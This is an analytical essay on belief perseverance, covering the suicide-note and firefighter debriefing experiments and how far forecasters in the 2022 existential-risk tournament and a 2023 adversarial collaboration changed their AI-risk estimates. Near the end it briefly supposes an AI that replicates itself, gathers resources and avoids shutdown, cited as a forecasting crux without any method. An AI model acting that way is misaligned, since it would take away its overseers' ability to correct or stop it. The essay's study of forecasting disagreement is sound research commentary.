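# Belief perseverance in views on AI risk and in false beliefs learned from AI

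## The false-feedback experiments of 1975 and what they established

Belief perseverance means continuing to hold a belief, fully or partly, after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. For example, a manager hears that a colleague failed an exam and thinks less of him. The manager then learns that the examiners mixed up two names, but still thinks a little less of the colleague. Social psychologists learned to produce this effect in the laboratory in the 1970s. It might also explain why forecasters who debated artificial intelligence (AI) risk in 2022 barely changed one another's minds, and what happens to a false belief learned from an AI system after someone corrects it. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the original experimenters did and how much of the belief remained in their experiments.

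The standard demonstration comes from Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*. Participants read suicide notes and tried to tell real ones from fakes. The experimenters presented the task as a measure of social sensitivity and empathy, so the scores mattered to participants. They had fixed the scores before anyone started. According to Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance*, an online reference page, a third of the participants were told they had been right 10 times out of 25, a third 17 times and a third 24 times. The experimenters then debriefed some participants, telling them that their scores were false, had nothing to do with their answers and had been assigned at random. Afterwards, participants predicted how well they would do on the task in future and rated their own ability.

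The two experiments involved 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The false scores continued to affect their predictions and self-ratings after the debriefing. The second experiment also included observers, who watched each participant receive her score and overheard the debriefing. They too kept their first impression of her ability.

Ross and colleagues compared two kinds of debriefing. In an outcome debriefing, people hear only that the feedback was false and assigned at random. In a process debriefing, they also hear how false impressions tend to persist. Outcome debriefing left substantial perseverance in both participants and observers, while process debriefing generally eliminated the participants' mistaken views of themselves. The reason for that success is unclear. The explanation may have helped people notice a mistake and undo it. It may also have shown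 them which answer the experimenters now wanted, since someone who has just heard about the danger of clinging to a false score has good reason to rate herself as average.

The observers' results help to rule out the simple explanation that people keep believing a score because it flatters them. If that were the reason, recipients should have stopped believing bad scores at the debriefing, and observers should have had little reason to keep believing anyone's score. Vanity may still play a part. *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (Miketta, 2018) describes a later experiment by Guenther and Alicke in which observers held on to a retracted bad score more than its recipients did.

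Another possibility is that participants did not believe the debriefing. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, point out that people who have just learned of one deception may suspect that the debriefing is setting them up for another. Two of the 1975 experimenters returned to this concern in a 1980 study that also allows a better estimate of how much belief survives.

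### How much belief remained

In an ordinary argument nobody can say exactly how far a person ought to move, so it is hard to call anyone too stubborn. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, argued that one case is clearer. When all the evidence behind a belief turns out to be fictitious, the belief ought to go back to where it was before. That standard allows a simple measure, the remaining share:

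remaining share = (belief after correction − baseline) / (belief before correction − baseline)

A share of 0 means that people returned fully to the baseline, and a share of 1 means that the correction had no effect. A share below 0 means that people overshot the baseline.

Anderson and colleagues gave Stanford undergraduates case studies of two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful, with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. For half of the students, the successful man took risks and the unsuccessful man avoided them; for the other half, it was the reverse. Every student wrote a page explaining the relationship between risk-taking and success. Most of them then read a debriefing which said that the experimenters had invented the crucial information, that other students had received the opposite version, and that the experimenters did not know the true relationship. All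 the students then gave their personal opinion on three measures: how strongly risk-taking goes with success, how four new trainees would fare, and how good and bad firefighters would answer new test items. Ten control students, who were not told which firefighter had succeeded, serve as the baseline. The last column of the table is calculated from the published means.

| Measure | Case studies suggested that risk-taking | No debriefing | After debriefing | Control | Remaining share |
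|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged link | helps | 51.8 | 36.0 | 25.5 | 0.40 |
| Judged link | hurts | −14.2 | −1.3 | 25.5 | 0.68 |
| New trainees | helps | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| New trainees | hurts | −2.0 | −1.3 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| New test items | helps | 41.8 | 31.7 | 19.4 | 0.55 |
| New test items | hurts | −10.9 | −5.5 | 19.4 | 0.82 |

In the first row, the case studies raised the judged link 26.3 points above the baseline, and debriefed students' judgments were still 10.5 points above it, or 40% of the increase.

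Anderson and colleagues wrote that the students' theories "survived virtually intact", because the drop after debriefing was not statistically significant. The table supports a weaker claim, since the effect shrank by between a fifth and three fifths, and an experiment with ten or twenty students in each group can easily miss a real drop of that size. These shares are rough because the figures before and after correction come from different students. In a second experiment, with 60 students, debriefing significantly weakened the beliefs. Overall, roughly half or more of the belief seems to have survived, on a question the students had little reason to care about.

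Disbelief in the debriefing does not seem to explain this. In interviews at the end, the students could describe the debriefing accurately, and none of them voiced suspicion of it. They thought the relationship they had examined was the correct one. One student from the group that had read about successful risk-takers warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", although students in the other group had come to believe that it was.

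### Explanations that outlast the data

That student's remark fits the mechanism that Anderson and colleagues proposed. People who notice a pattern look for a reason behind it. Students who read about a successful risk-taker often pictured a firefighter entering a burning building to save the occupants while a timid colleague stood by. Those who read the opposite version pictured a careful firefighter weighing the dangers while a reckless trainee rushed in. Neither story depends on the two case studies, so each remains plausible after the experimenters withdraw the cases and still makes the conclusion seem likely.

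In their second experiment they tested this by asking only some of the debriefed students for a written explanation. This time they told the debriefed students that both the firefighters' records and test answers were invented. Without debriefing, students who had read opposite case studies differed by 111 points in their ratings of the link between risk-taking and success. Debriefing cut the gap to 54 points among students who had written no explanation, but only to 74 points among those who had written one. On the new test items, the gap fell from 81 points to 36 without an explanation and to 68 with one.

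This is decent evidence that explaining makes a belief harder to dislodge, but no group wrote an explanation and then skipped the debriefing. Writing may therefore have strengthened the belief at the outset, and debriefing could then have removed the same proportion of a stronger belief. The effect of explanation was significant on the other two measures and on all three combined, but not on the judged link alone. Some perseverance also appeared in students who had not been asked for an explanation. They may have made one up unprompted, but the experimenters did not observe this.

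Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff made a more direct challenge in 1985, in *The Transparency of Denial*, by warning some participants, before they received the feedback, that it would be false. If perseverance comes from explanations that people build while they still trust the score, the false score should not have influenced these participants. It still did, much as it influenced people who learned the truth afterwards. Wegner and his colleagues concluded that attribution (the search for causes) was probably not the main reason for the effect, and suggested that people who hear a statement together with its denial take in the statement more readily than the denial.

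A defender of the causal account could reply that people can explain an outcome without believing it happened. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who explained a merely possible outcome in someone's life came to think that outcome more likely. A forewarned participant could likewise wonder why she might score badly, find some reasons, and still hold them afterward. The drawback of this reply is that the causal account no longer requires anyone to have believed the evidence. It seems safest to treat explanation as something that strengthens perseverance, and to leave open whether it is the main cause.

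### Remedies and later tests

If a one-sided explanation sustains a belief, constructing the opposite explanation should weaken it. Lord, Lepper and Preston developed this idea into a general remedy in *Considering the opposite* (1984). They traced several biases to a failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs, and they prompted people to consider those possibilities in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. This corrected more bias than telling people to be fair and unbiased. Neither experiment centred on evidence that the experimenters had given and then withdrawn, so support for using the remedy against belief perseverance itself has to come from other tests.

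Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, used the firefighter example again. They measured the opinions of 366 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, on a scale from 1 (risk-taking goes with failure) to 7 (risk-taking goes with success). The average opinion began at 4.26, rose to 5.55 after participants read about an invented study and two invented firefighters, and fell to 5.10 when they learned that the study had never taken place. The remaining share of the shift is 0.84 / 1.29, or about 0.65. This figure is more reliable than any in the 1980 table because the same people gave all three answers, and it falls in the same range.

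Siebert and Siebert then tested three remedies on the 251 participants who still showed the effect. Each remedy began with a reminder that the study was invented. One group then wrote at least three arguments for the opposite view. Another read about belief perseverance, with an example and a warning, which comes close to a process debriefing. A third read three ready-made arguments for the opposite view and spent time thinking about them. A comparison group filled in an unrelated questionnaire, and its remaining share stayed at about 0.80. The share fell to 0.46 for those who wrote their own arguments, to 0.41 for those who learned about the bias, and to −0.07 for those who read the ready-made arguments.

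The last figure may not mean that the false belief was gone. Three arguments against risk-taking are new evidence of a sort, and they would probably lower the opinion of someone who had never seen the invented study, so they may have offset what remained of the belief without removing it. Testing this would require giving the same arguments to people with no false belief to correct. The result for learning about the bias is more informative and more sobering, because about two fifths of the effect remained among people who had persevered in the first place, whereas process debriefing in 1975 generally eliminated the mistaken self-perceptions.

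Miketta's findings on debriefing are even less encouraging. In five studies, she gave some participants threatening feedback about themselves and then debriefed them. Lower well-being and more hostile readings of other people's behaviour outlasted the debriefing, and a meta-analysis of the five studies confirmed the pattern. Participants reported unwanted aftereffects for a day or longer. These are mostly measures of feeling, though, and a bad mood can last after someone stops believing what caused it. In Miketta's work with distressing films, viewers still reported aftereffects three weeks later, even though nobody had deceived them. Her results are therefore strong evidence against the assumption that a debriefing leaves people as they were, but weaker evidence about whether participants still believed the feedback.

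Several other studies point the opposite way. In *Unringing the bell*, a study of planted false memories, 52% of participants believed before the debriefing that an invented event had happened to them, 6.8% believed it immediately afterwards, and 8% believed it three days later. If nobody would have believed in the event without the experimenters' suggestion, the share of the suggestion's effect that remained immediately after the debriefing is about 0.13. *Debriefing works*, which followed up a fake-news experiment after a week, found that people judged the debunked stories less believable than fake stories they had never seen. In *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, participants who learned that an accused scientist had been cleared thought about as well of him as people who had never read the accusation.

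One plausible explanation for the gap between 0.65 and 0.13 is that some corrections settle the question and others don't. A participant who learns that an event never happened, or that a scientist is innocent, can replace the false answer with a true one. The firefighter debriefing withdraws the evidence and leaves the reader to decide, with almost no evidence, whether bold firefighters do better. Similarly, a woman who learned in the suicide-note debriefing that her score was random still did not know how good she was at the task. Greenspan and Loftus found something compatible with this explanation in a study of eyewitness memory with 439 participants. A typical debriefing left some of the effect of misleading questions in place, while one that named and described the specific false details eliminated it. Nobody appears to have varied only whether the correction settles the question, so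 the explanation remains a conjecture.

### Effects that look similar

Three other things can produce the same outward result, a person who does not move, and they call for different remedies.

The continued influence effect is the tendency of retracted information to keep affecting people's reasoning, even when they remember the retraction. For example, a news report might blame a warehouse fire on stored paint, and a later bulletin might say there was no paint. A reader who remembers the bulletin may still mention paint when asked why the smoke was so thick. In the classic experiments on this effect, researchers retract one detail of a longer story and count how often people still rely on it. In belief perseverance experiments, they retract the whole basis of an opinion and then ask people for that opinion. Siebert and Siebert note that newer work on continued influence has been moving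 away from the traditional format, and the two kinds of experiment are no longer sharply distinct.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already thinks. For example, a doctor who trusts a drug reads two trials, neither of which has been retracted, and quickly accepts the favourable one but finds six flaws in the other. The bias can help a discredited belief survive, but it operates just as well on sound evidence.

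A justified strong prior is different again, because it involves no error. A chemist who learns that one of forty experiments supporting a law was fraudulent should hardly change her mind. Anderson and colleagues granted that it can be more irrational to give way to every challenge than to keep a theory that has proved itself. They also granted that even a worthless data set may remind a person of good reasons she had overlooked, and someone who keeps those reasons after the data are discredited has done nothing wrong. They answered by pointing to the random assignment. Students went on believing that risk-taking helps or hurts depending on which case studies they had been given, and the true relationship cannot be both stronger and weaker than they had thought at the start. Each student's reasons may have been respectable, but the assignment determined which reasons came to mind, and the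 debriefing did not prompt students to look for the others.

We can give that answer only because the experimenters knew where each belief came from and had removed its whole basis. Outside the laboratory, people usually hold a view for several reasons, some of them forgotten, and the challenges they meet are usually counterarguments. So in any later case we should ask whether someone discredited the evidence that produced the belief or the person only heard opposing arguments. A forecaster who keeps her estimate of AI risk after reading a rival's case has not necessarily shown belief perseverance, because her own evidence may be as good as before. A person who learns that an AI system's answer was false, and who had no other reason to believe it, is much closer to the woman with the suicide notes.

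## The 2022 tournament in which forecasters barely moved one another

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together people who disagreed about threats to humanity's survival, rewarded them for persuading one another, and recorded their probability estimates throughout. It is an obvious place to look for belief perseverance in views on AI risk, because the participants had four months to argue and many had a record of forecasting well.

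Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people whose short-range forecasts had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate or long-run risk in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but those numbers seem to be swapped. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of two versions of the tournament paper, quotes a footnote saying that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished. A reader's comment under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts the dropout rates at 19% and 51%. Together, these figures imply that about 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started.

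### The stages and the payments

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with one of the organisers, an economist and the institute's research director. Karger describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that each included both groups. In the fourth, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants also wrote rationales for their forecasts at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

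All participants answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, so people who gave different numbers were answering the same question. According to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

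Experts and superforecasters agreed more about when advanced AI would arrive than about its consequences. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of capabilities. Experts expected one by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. But experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The more worried participants expected faster progress, doubted that developers could give AI systems human values, and thought that people would deploy dangerous systems anyway. The less worried expected progress to slow and thought that regulators or collective caution would keep risky systems out of use.

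For the short-range questions, the organisers set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people can expect to earn most by reporting what they really believe. A small bonus due in 2100 would not motivate anyone today, so the organisers did not pay for accuracy on the long-range questions, including those on AI extinction. Participants gave their own probabilities unpaid, then earned rewards for predicting what superforecasters and experts would answer. The organisers mainly report the unpaid probabilities. To encourage persuasion, they also gave cash to the participants whose comments and explanations teammates voted most useful.

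### How far the forecasts moved

Karger gives the median probability that forecasters assigned to AI causing human extinction by 2100, both at the first stage and at the end of the tournament. The log-odds in the table are calculated from those medians.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at first | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 points |
| Probability at the end | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 points |
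| Log-odds at first | −5.29 | −2.75 | 2.54 |
| Log-odds at the end | −5.57 | −3.48 | 2.09 |

In percentage points, the gap fell by slightly more than half. In log-odds it fell by only about 18%. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

An event with a 50% probability has log-odds of 0, and less likely events have negative log-odds. The scale suits this problem because it shows equal responses to evidence as equal shifts. Suppose some piece of evidence is twice as likely to turn up if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, it doubles everyone's odds and so adds 0.69 to their log-odds, wherever they started. In percentage points, it raises a 6% forecast to 11.3% but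 a 0.5% forecast only to 1.0%. The first forecaster would then seem far more open to evidence, although both had responded in the same way.

Percentage points still matter for some purposes. A government that wants to keep a risk below 5% will care that the experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. But log-odds are the better measure of how people respond to argument. In log-odds, the experts' median moved 0.72 towards the superforecasters, while the superforecasters' median moved 0.28 away from the experts, a shift that is almost invisible in percentage points. If each group had given the other's view as much weight as its own, they would have met halfway on the log-odds scale, at about 1.8%. The experts' median covered more than half the distance to that figure, so the usual summary, that neither side moved, fits the superforecasters considerably better than it fits the experts.

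It is less clear that persuasion caused the experts' shift. Karger suggests that news during the tournament might have reassured them, because people were paying more attention to AI safety. If both groups read the news in the same way, it should have lowered everyone's log-odds by a similar amount. That could account for the superforecasters' whole move and for 0.28 of the experts' 0.72. Karger also warns against relying on the change's statistical significance (p < 0.05), because it assumes independent forecasts and these forecasters had spent months reading one another's arguments.

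### Who was still there at the end

A more basic problem with the experts' shift is that the two medians may not describe the same people. If five experts forecast 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, their median is 6%. If the two most worried experts then leave, the median falls to 3%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Only 32 of the 80 experts specialised in AI, so a few departures could have noticeably changed the median.

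Karger does not say whether the medians cover the same people. According to the footnote quoted in *Deep Analysis*, the paper includes data from dropouts "in relevant analyses", but that does not settle whether the final median includes their early forecasts. If it does, those who stayed must have moved more than the medians suggest, but if it does not, the whole change could be due to people leaving.

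Karger called dropout "a big problem" for measuring changes in belief, and said it might lead people to underestimate how much a full group would have updated (changed their probabilities in response to evidence or argument). He also thought that those who left would not have updated much anyway, but he gives no evidence for this. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) is one of two outside evaluations of the 2023 working paper. *Deep Analysis* lists possible bias from dropout among the evaluations' concerns, and found no formal analysis of it in the version published in 2025.

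The finding that forecasters' views did not move much is fairly secure despite the dropouts, because the Forecasting Research Institute reports that few minds changed "even among the most active participants". The fall from 6% to 3% is much less secure, and it is too weak to support a theory that experts are open-minded.

### Confirmation-seeking when feedback is remote

The organisers' explanation is that people look for support for what they already think when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that the result is puzzling if participants were sifting clues methodically, as Bayes' theorem requires, but less so if they were searching for confirming evidence "as the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded". Election forecasts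 are tested within months, but someone who misjudges the year 2100 will probably never have to explain the mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already named slow feedback as a difficulty for this kind of forecasting in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, before the tournament began.

They offer two findings in support. The strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, as we would expect if knowing they would be scored restrained them. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, which suggests that they had not taken in how many capable people disagreed with them.

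Both findings fit the explanation, but they fit others about as well. A person who thinks the danger will come from systems decades away should also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Karger himself says in the interview that it is hard to tell whether a curve is exponential or flat near its start. Someone who works among worried colleagues may also overestimate other people's worry without having searched selectively for anything. Both findings also concern the worried side, but the superforecasters' median was the one that moved away from the opposing view.

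The tournament's data don't allow the natural test, which is to see whether people updated more on questions with early answers than on questions about 2100. Too few participants gave both a first and a revised forecast on the short-range questions, which Karger counts as a flaw in the design.

One result suggests that distant feedback alone is not enough to keep forecasters apart. Experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical probabilities, about 0.004%, for extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. No one will score those forecasts any sooner than the ones about AI, but both groups could work from a long record of asteroid impacts. If confirmation-seeking explains the stalemate over AI, it probably needs ambiguous evidence as well as distant feedback.

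The 2025 paper also discusses public commitment. In passages that *Deep Analysis* quotes, Karger and his co-authors note that participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and that people change their minds more easily in private, when they have not taken a public position. They say their decision on anonymity "may have been a mistake" and suggest keeping judgments anonymous throughout the next tournament. This seems sensible, although one participant complained about a team made up of "mostly anonymous usernames", so public commitment may have been weak in some teams and strong in others.

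In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Karger and colleagues write of "confirmatory evidence". In the interview, Karger says that it is very hard to change strongly held beliefs, which is a broader and safer claim than belief perseverance. Neither the abstract nor his discussion of failed persuasion in the interview uses the term "belief perseverance", so calling the XPT a case of it is an added interpretation.

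### Other reasons for staying put

Several participants blamed the format. In comments under the institute's announcement, one recalled that they had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, waited more than a week for feedback, and forgotten the subject by the time it came. Another had often changed views in conversation but could not remember ever doing so in a written comment thread. Karger, who read many of the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing". The organisers held no calls, required no minimum hours of debate and gave the discussions little guidance.

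Fatigue and bad threads probably did reduce updating, but they can't easily explain why the most active participants also barely moved. One person who had complained thought that effort had declined but that other causes mattered more. Avital Morris, writing with the institute about plans for another tournament, says the organisers had expected debate to bring the two sides together. They proposed a stricter format in which each side must show that it understands an argument before answering it. A 2023 follow-up study used a more structured debate.

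The same participant wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". Such loyalty could have formed, since people spent a whole stage with their own group before they met the other. But nobody measured loyalty, and the organisers had no comparison group that started in mixed teams. Median forecasts for each stage would help a little. For instance, if the experts' forecasts fell while they were still talking only to one another, the superforecasters' arguments can't have been the reason.

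The choice of experts affects the size of the disagreement more than its persistence. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, younger than most people would expect and with closer ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and in which many people give AI risk high priority. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Other experts might well have started with lower estimates of the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found the least concern among those who knew least about AI safety. Selection may also have affected the superforecasters, but in the other direction. Three of them told Karger that they declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong. None of this explains why participants kept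 their views, unless the selection favoured people who had already made up their minds.

The probabilities people gave may also mean very little. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public the same questions and got a median of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100. They then showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities of rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked again. The median dropped to one in 30 million, although nobody had offered any arguments about AI. In log-odds that is a fall of about 13.3, more than five times the original gap between the experts and the superforecasters. When the organisers later removed the lowest reference probability, several people chose the lowest one remaining, apparently to express "very unlikely" rather than a particular number.

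An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but as of the 2024 interview nobody had tried the experiment on them. Even a much smaller effect would far exceed the superforecasters' shift from 0.5% to 0.38%, so that shift is weak evidence that their views hardened. Instability is a poor explanation of the stalemate, though, because forecasts that change with the wording of a question should also change during four months of argument, and these mostly did not. At most, rounding may have hidden some real changes, since a person whose worry has fallen by a third may still write down 1%.

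The remaining possibility is that many participants had no good reason to update. An argument carries little new information for someone who has already weighed and answered it. Of the experts, 44% reported that they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on risks to humanity's survival, and they had presumably met most of the sceptics' points. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers some support from outside the tournament. After a public event on AI risk at Harvard, 60% of the attendees with little previous knowledge of the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the few self-described experts, the only changes were downward. People who choose to attend such an event may be unusually receptive, but the results fit the idea that arguments mainly move people who haven't heard them before.

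This account is weaker for the superforecasters. Only 11% of them had spent that much time on such risks, so some must have been new to the detailed case, and their median still went down. They may have considered the case and found it unconvincing. They may also have held a general view of the world that arguments about AI did not change. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI disasters tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological disasters too, and Karger thinks beliefs about how fragile the world is may explain this.

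Even when an argument is familiar, a forecaster who hears it learns that a capable person on the other side still accepts it. If the two groups were equally reliable, that alone should perhaps have moved them towards each other. But each had an excuse for discounting the other, because the experts lacked a forecasting record and the superforecasters lacked specialist knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate on short-range questions, but neither group could have known this in 2022.

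### Whether anyone's evidence had collapsed

Nobody in the XPT systematically discredited the evidence behind anyone's view, so the main condition for belief perseverance was missing. Participants heard objections to views that rested on years of reading, models of technological progress and a general sense of how the world works, and most of that support was as good after the tournament as before. Nobody recorded what these people thought before they first met the evidence, so there is no baseline for calculating the remaining share. The organisers also did not assign opinions at random, as the experimenters did with the firefighter case studies. One group's number may be roughly right, so their continued disagreement does not show that either group made an error.

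In laboratory work, Anderson, Lepper and Ross found some evidence that writing an explanation for a belief makes it harder to dislodge. The XPT also asked people to explain their forecasts in writing before they had met the other side, which may have entrenched both groups. If so, the same mechanism affected beliefs whose evidence had not been discredited. A comparison group that gave numbers without rationales could have tested this.

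A few individual exchanges came closer to the laboratory case. Karger remembers an expert who based forecasts on *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own estimates of such risks. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the two made no progress. The expert was free to reject this challenge to the source, since Ord had retracted nothing. In other threads, which were the closest the tournament came to a correction, someone pointed out a key fact that a forecaster had overlooked, and the forecaster agreed and changed the number. Karger gives no count of these exchanges, and they may be easy to remember because they were rare.

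## What later debates and events did to views on AI risk

People who complained about the XPT wanted more time, closer engagement and real conversation, and in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people roughly those conditions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the format an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

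The project lasted eight weeks. Sceptics read essays arguing for concern and could question AI risk experts in three sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Both groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In log-odds, the medians moved by 0.18 and 0.29, which closed about 8% of the gap between them.

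Even that overstates how much the debate persuaded people. Among the sceptics, five people raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typo; their mean forecast fell slightly, while their median rose. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which seems more like something a person might learn in a debate.

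Tetlock's *Vita* lists a 2025 journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*. Small changes in belief also occur in disputes on other subjects. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

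### What kept the two groups apart

Misunderstanding seems to have been a minor cause of the disagreement. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments. The concerned participants correctly reported the sceptics' view that many things would have to go wrong and that killing every human is hard. The sceptics correctly reported that AI was advancing faster than people had predicted and that nobody knew how to make powerful systems reliably pursue human goals. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had failed to engage, which seems about right. The researchers were themselves the judges of the summaries, some participants still felt misunderstood, and a person can repeat an argument without appreciating its strength. But it is hard to claim that sceptics who spent 80 hours on the subject never seriously considered it.

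The groups disagreed more about how soon AI would become dangerous than about whether it would become powerful. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. Sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Concerned participants gave these outcomes a 40% chance. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

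The near-agreement over a thousand years calls for some caution, because that question covered more outcomes as well as more time, and estimates for remote events can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Still, it makes "sceptic" a slightly misleading label. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The groups also disagreed about catastrophes that would leave survivors. The sceptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, while the other group's was 32%.

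These numbers reflect different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on such arguments, and often started from the fate of large mammals after humans arrived. A better long argument will do little to persuade someone who gives such arguments little weight. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman Podcast, similarly divides the opposing positions into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Correcting a factual premise may leave the other three kinds unchanged.

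### Cruxes and the limits of expected persuasion

The participants spent much of the project looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger risk. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas, mostly about events before 2030. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and chose four for about an hour's work each. For every question, participants estimated how likely the crux was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it occurred. Rosenberg and colleagues then worked out the probability of catastrophe if it did not occur, using the rule that a coherent set of forecasts has to obey:

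P(catastrophe) = P(crux) × P(catastrophe if crux) + P(no crux) × P(catastrophe if no crux)

In their illustration, a concerned forecaster starts at 25% and gives the crux a 20% chance of occurring. She will drop to 6.2% if it occurs and rise to about 29.7% if it doesn't. The average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, or 25%, which is her starting estimate.

Her estimate is certain to move, with a one-in-five chance of falling 18.8 points and a four-in-five chance of rising 4.7. These balance, so she expects no net change. If she expected to end up at 20% on average, she would have reason to say 20% today. For the same reason, a run of small moves in one direction isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Someone who fears a rare, alarming discovery should become slightly less worried in most months that pass without one.

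The best shared crux was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of 5.35%.

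The figure is so small partly because of how probabilities average out. If two people agree on how likely a crux is, neither expects their estimate to change on average, so the expected gap between them stays the same unless the answer could reverse whose estimate is higher. A crux can be expected to bring them together only if they disagree about its probability, because then the answer should surprise one of them more than the other.

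Suppose that a concerned forecaster thinks a dangerous finding is 60% likely, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% with the finding and 17.5% without it. A sceptic thinks the finding is 20% likely, and puts the risk at 3% with it and 0.5% without it. Their overall forecasts are 25% and 1%, a gap of 24 points. The gap would widen to 27 points with the finding and narrow to 17 without it. An observer who thinks the finding is 40% likely should expect an average gap of 21 points, so seven eighths of the disagreement would remain even though the two forecasters have such different expectations about the next few years.

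The sceptics also start so low that nearly all of the convergence, measured in percentage points, has to come from the concerned side. A forecaster at 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the whole 0.1%. In a parallel illustration, a sceptic at 1% rises to 3.37% if a crux occurs. That is only 2.37 percentage points, but the rise in log-odds is 1.24, not far short of the concerned forecaster's fall of 1.62.

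The effect is also limited because people can learn only so much about 2100 from events before 2030, and because they may interpret the same event differently. A worried person may picture an AI that resists shutdown as defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a case that only technically meets the definition. The search may also have missed better questions, and nobody asked how people would respond if several surprising events happened together.

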